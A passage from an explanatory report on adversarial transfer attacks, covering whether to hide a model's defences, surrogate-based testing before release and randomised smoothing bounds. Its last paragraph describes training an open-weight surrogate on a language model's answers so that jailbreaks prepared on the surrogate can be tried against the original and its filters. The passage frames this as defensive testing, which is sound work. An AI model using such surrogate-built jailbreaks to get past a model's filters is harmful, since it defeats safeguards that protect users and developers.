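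Much of the gain also comes from accuracy on unattacked images rather than from misleading the attacker. Without an attack, the ordinary ImageNet models misclassified 24.22% of images and the defended ones 28.34%. Beyond these errors, VNI-FGSM adds 33.94 or 10.62 percentage points to an ordinary target's error rate, depending on the surrogate, and 1.67 or 8.07 points to a defended target's. By this measure, the defended model does better against both surrogates, so the owner would have no reason to use the ordinary one. Subtracting the errors made without an attack also removes the benefit of secrecy in 7 of the 11 cases.

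The owner also doesn't have to hide its policy to get whatever benefit there is. In the game's transparent version, the owner can announce only a definite choice. If it could instead announce that it uses an ordinary model 21.5% of the time and keep only each draw secret, the attacker's best error rate would still be 36.07%. This follows from the minimax theorem for zero-sum games.

The game covers only whether a model is defended. Hiding how it is defended may protect it more, since an attacker who knew the method could train a closer surrogate. However, outsiders need such details to find mistakes in a defence. Feng's group could test the stateful detectors because their designs were public, and the tests showed that the reported attack success rates of 0% were badly misleading. The loss of security from openness in Fenaux's results is tiny by comparison. The case for secrecy is stronger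 for a model's exact weights and filters, because disclosing them would give attackers white-box access.

### Testing with surrogates before release

A developer can also use surrogates to find weaknesses before attackers do. Cox and Bunzel propose using surrogates both similar and dissimilar to the model, with at least three in total and preferably five or more. For convolutional image networks, they suggest centred kernel alignment (CKA) scores above about 0.55 for the similar group and below about 0.35 for the dissimilar one. Attacks built on the similar surrogates should be the most likely to transfer, while those built on the dissimilar ones may expose weaknesses that the first group misses. The developer would then use a regression on the results to estimate the overall risk. Cox and Bunzel report no experiments, so nobody yet knows how well this estimate predicts real attacks.

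They consider complete coverage infeasible because there are too many possible surrogates, attacks and alterations. A simple calculation shows how little a clean result rules out. Suppose a developer draws $n$ surrogates at random from those that attackers might use, and none produces a successful attack. With 95% confidence, the share of surrogates that would succeed is then below

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

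With five surrogates the limit is 45%, and with 24 it is about 12%. Real attackers don't choose at random, so even these limits may be too optimistic.

Some methods do give guarantees for any surrogate, but only for small changes. In randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in 2019, the owner classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the most common answer has a probability of at least $p$, above one half, no alteration shorter than

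$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the result. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the owner estimates $p$ by sampling. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, $R$ is about 0.58. Changing every value in a 224 × 224 colour image by 4/255 gives an alteration of length 6.1, more than ten times what the guarantee covers. The many noisy copies also make each answer expensive.

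Choosing surrogates carefully probably matters more than using many. PubDef's results suggest including models trained in different ways, especially hardened ones. Selecting by CKA alone might not ensure that variety, since CKA compares how models represent ordinary images. Developers should also include the public model theirs was derived from, if there is one.

The developer of a language model can go further and build the surrogate an attacker would want, by training an open-weight model on its own model's harmless answers, as Angell's group did. It can then test whether jailbreaks prepared on the surrogate work on the original. The developer doesn't need fraudulent accounts to collect the answers, and can run the test with and without its filters to see which layer stops each attack. It would have to repeat the test as stronger open-weight models appear, because an attacker can use a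 surrogate released after the target.
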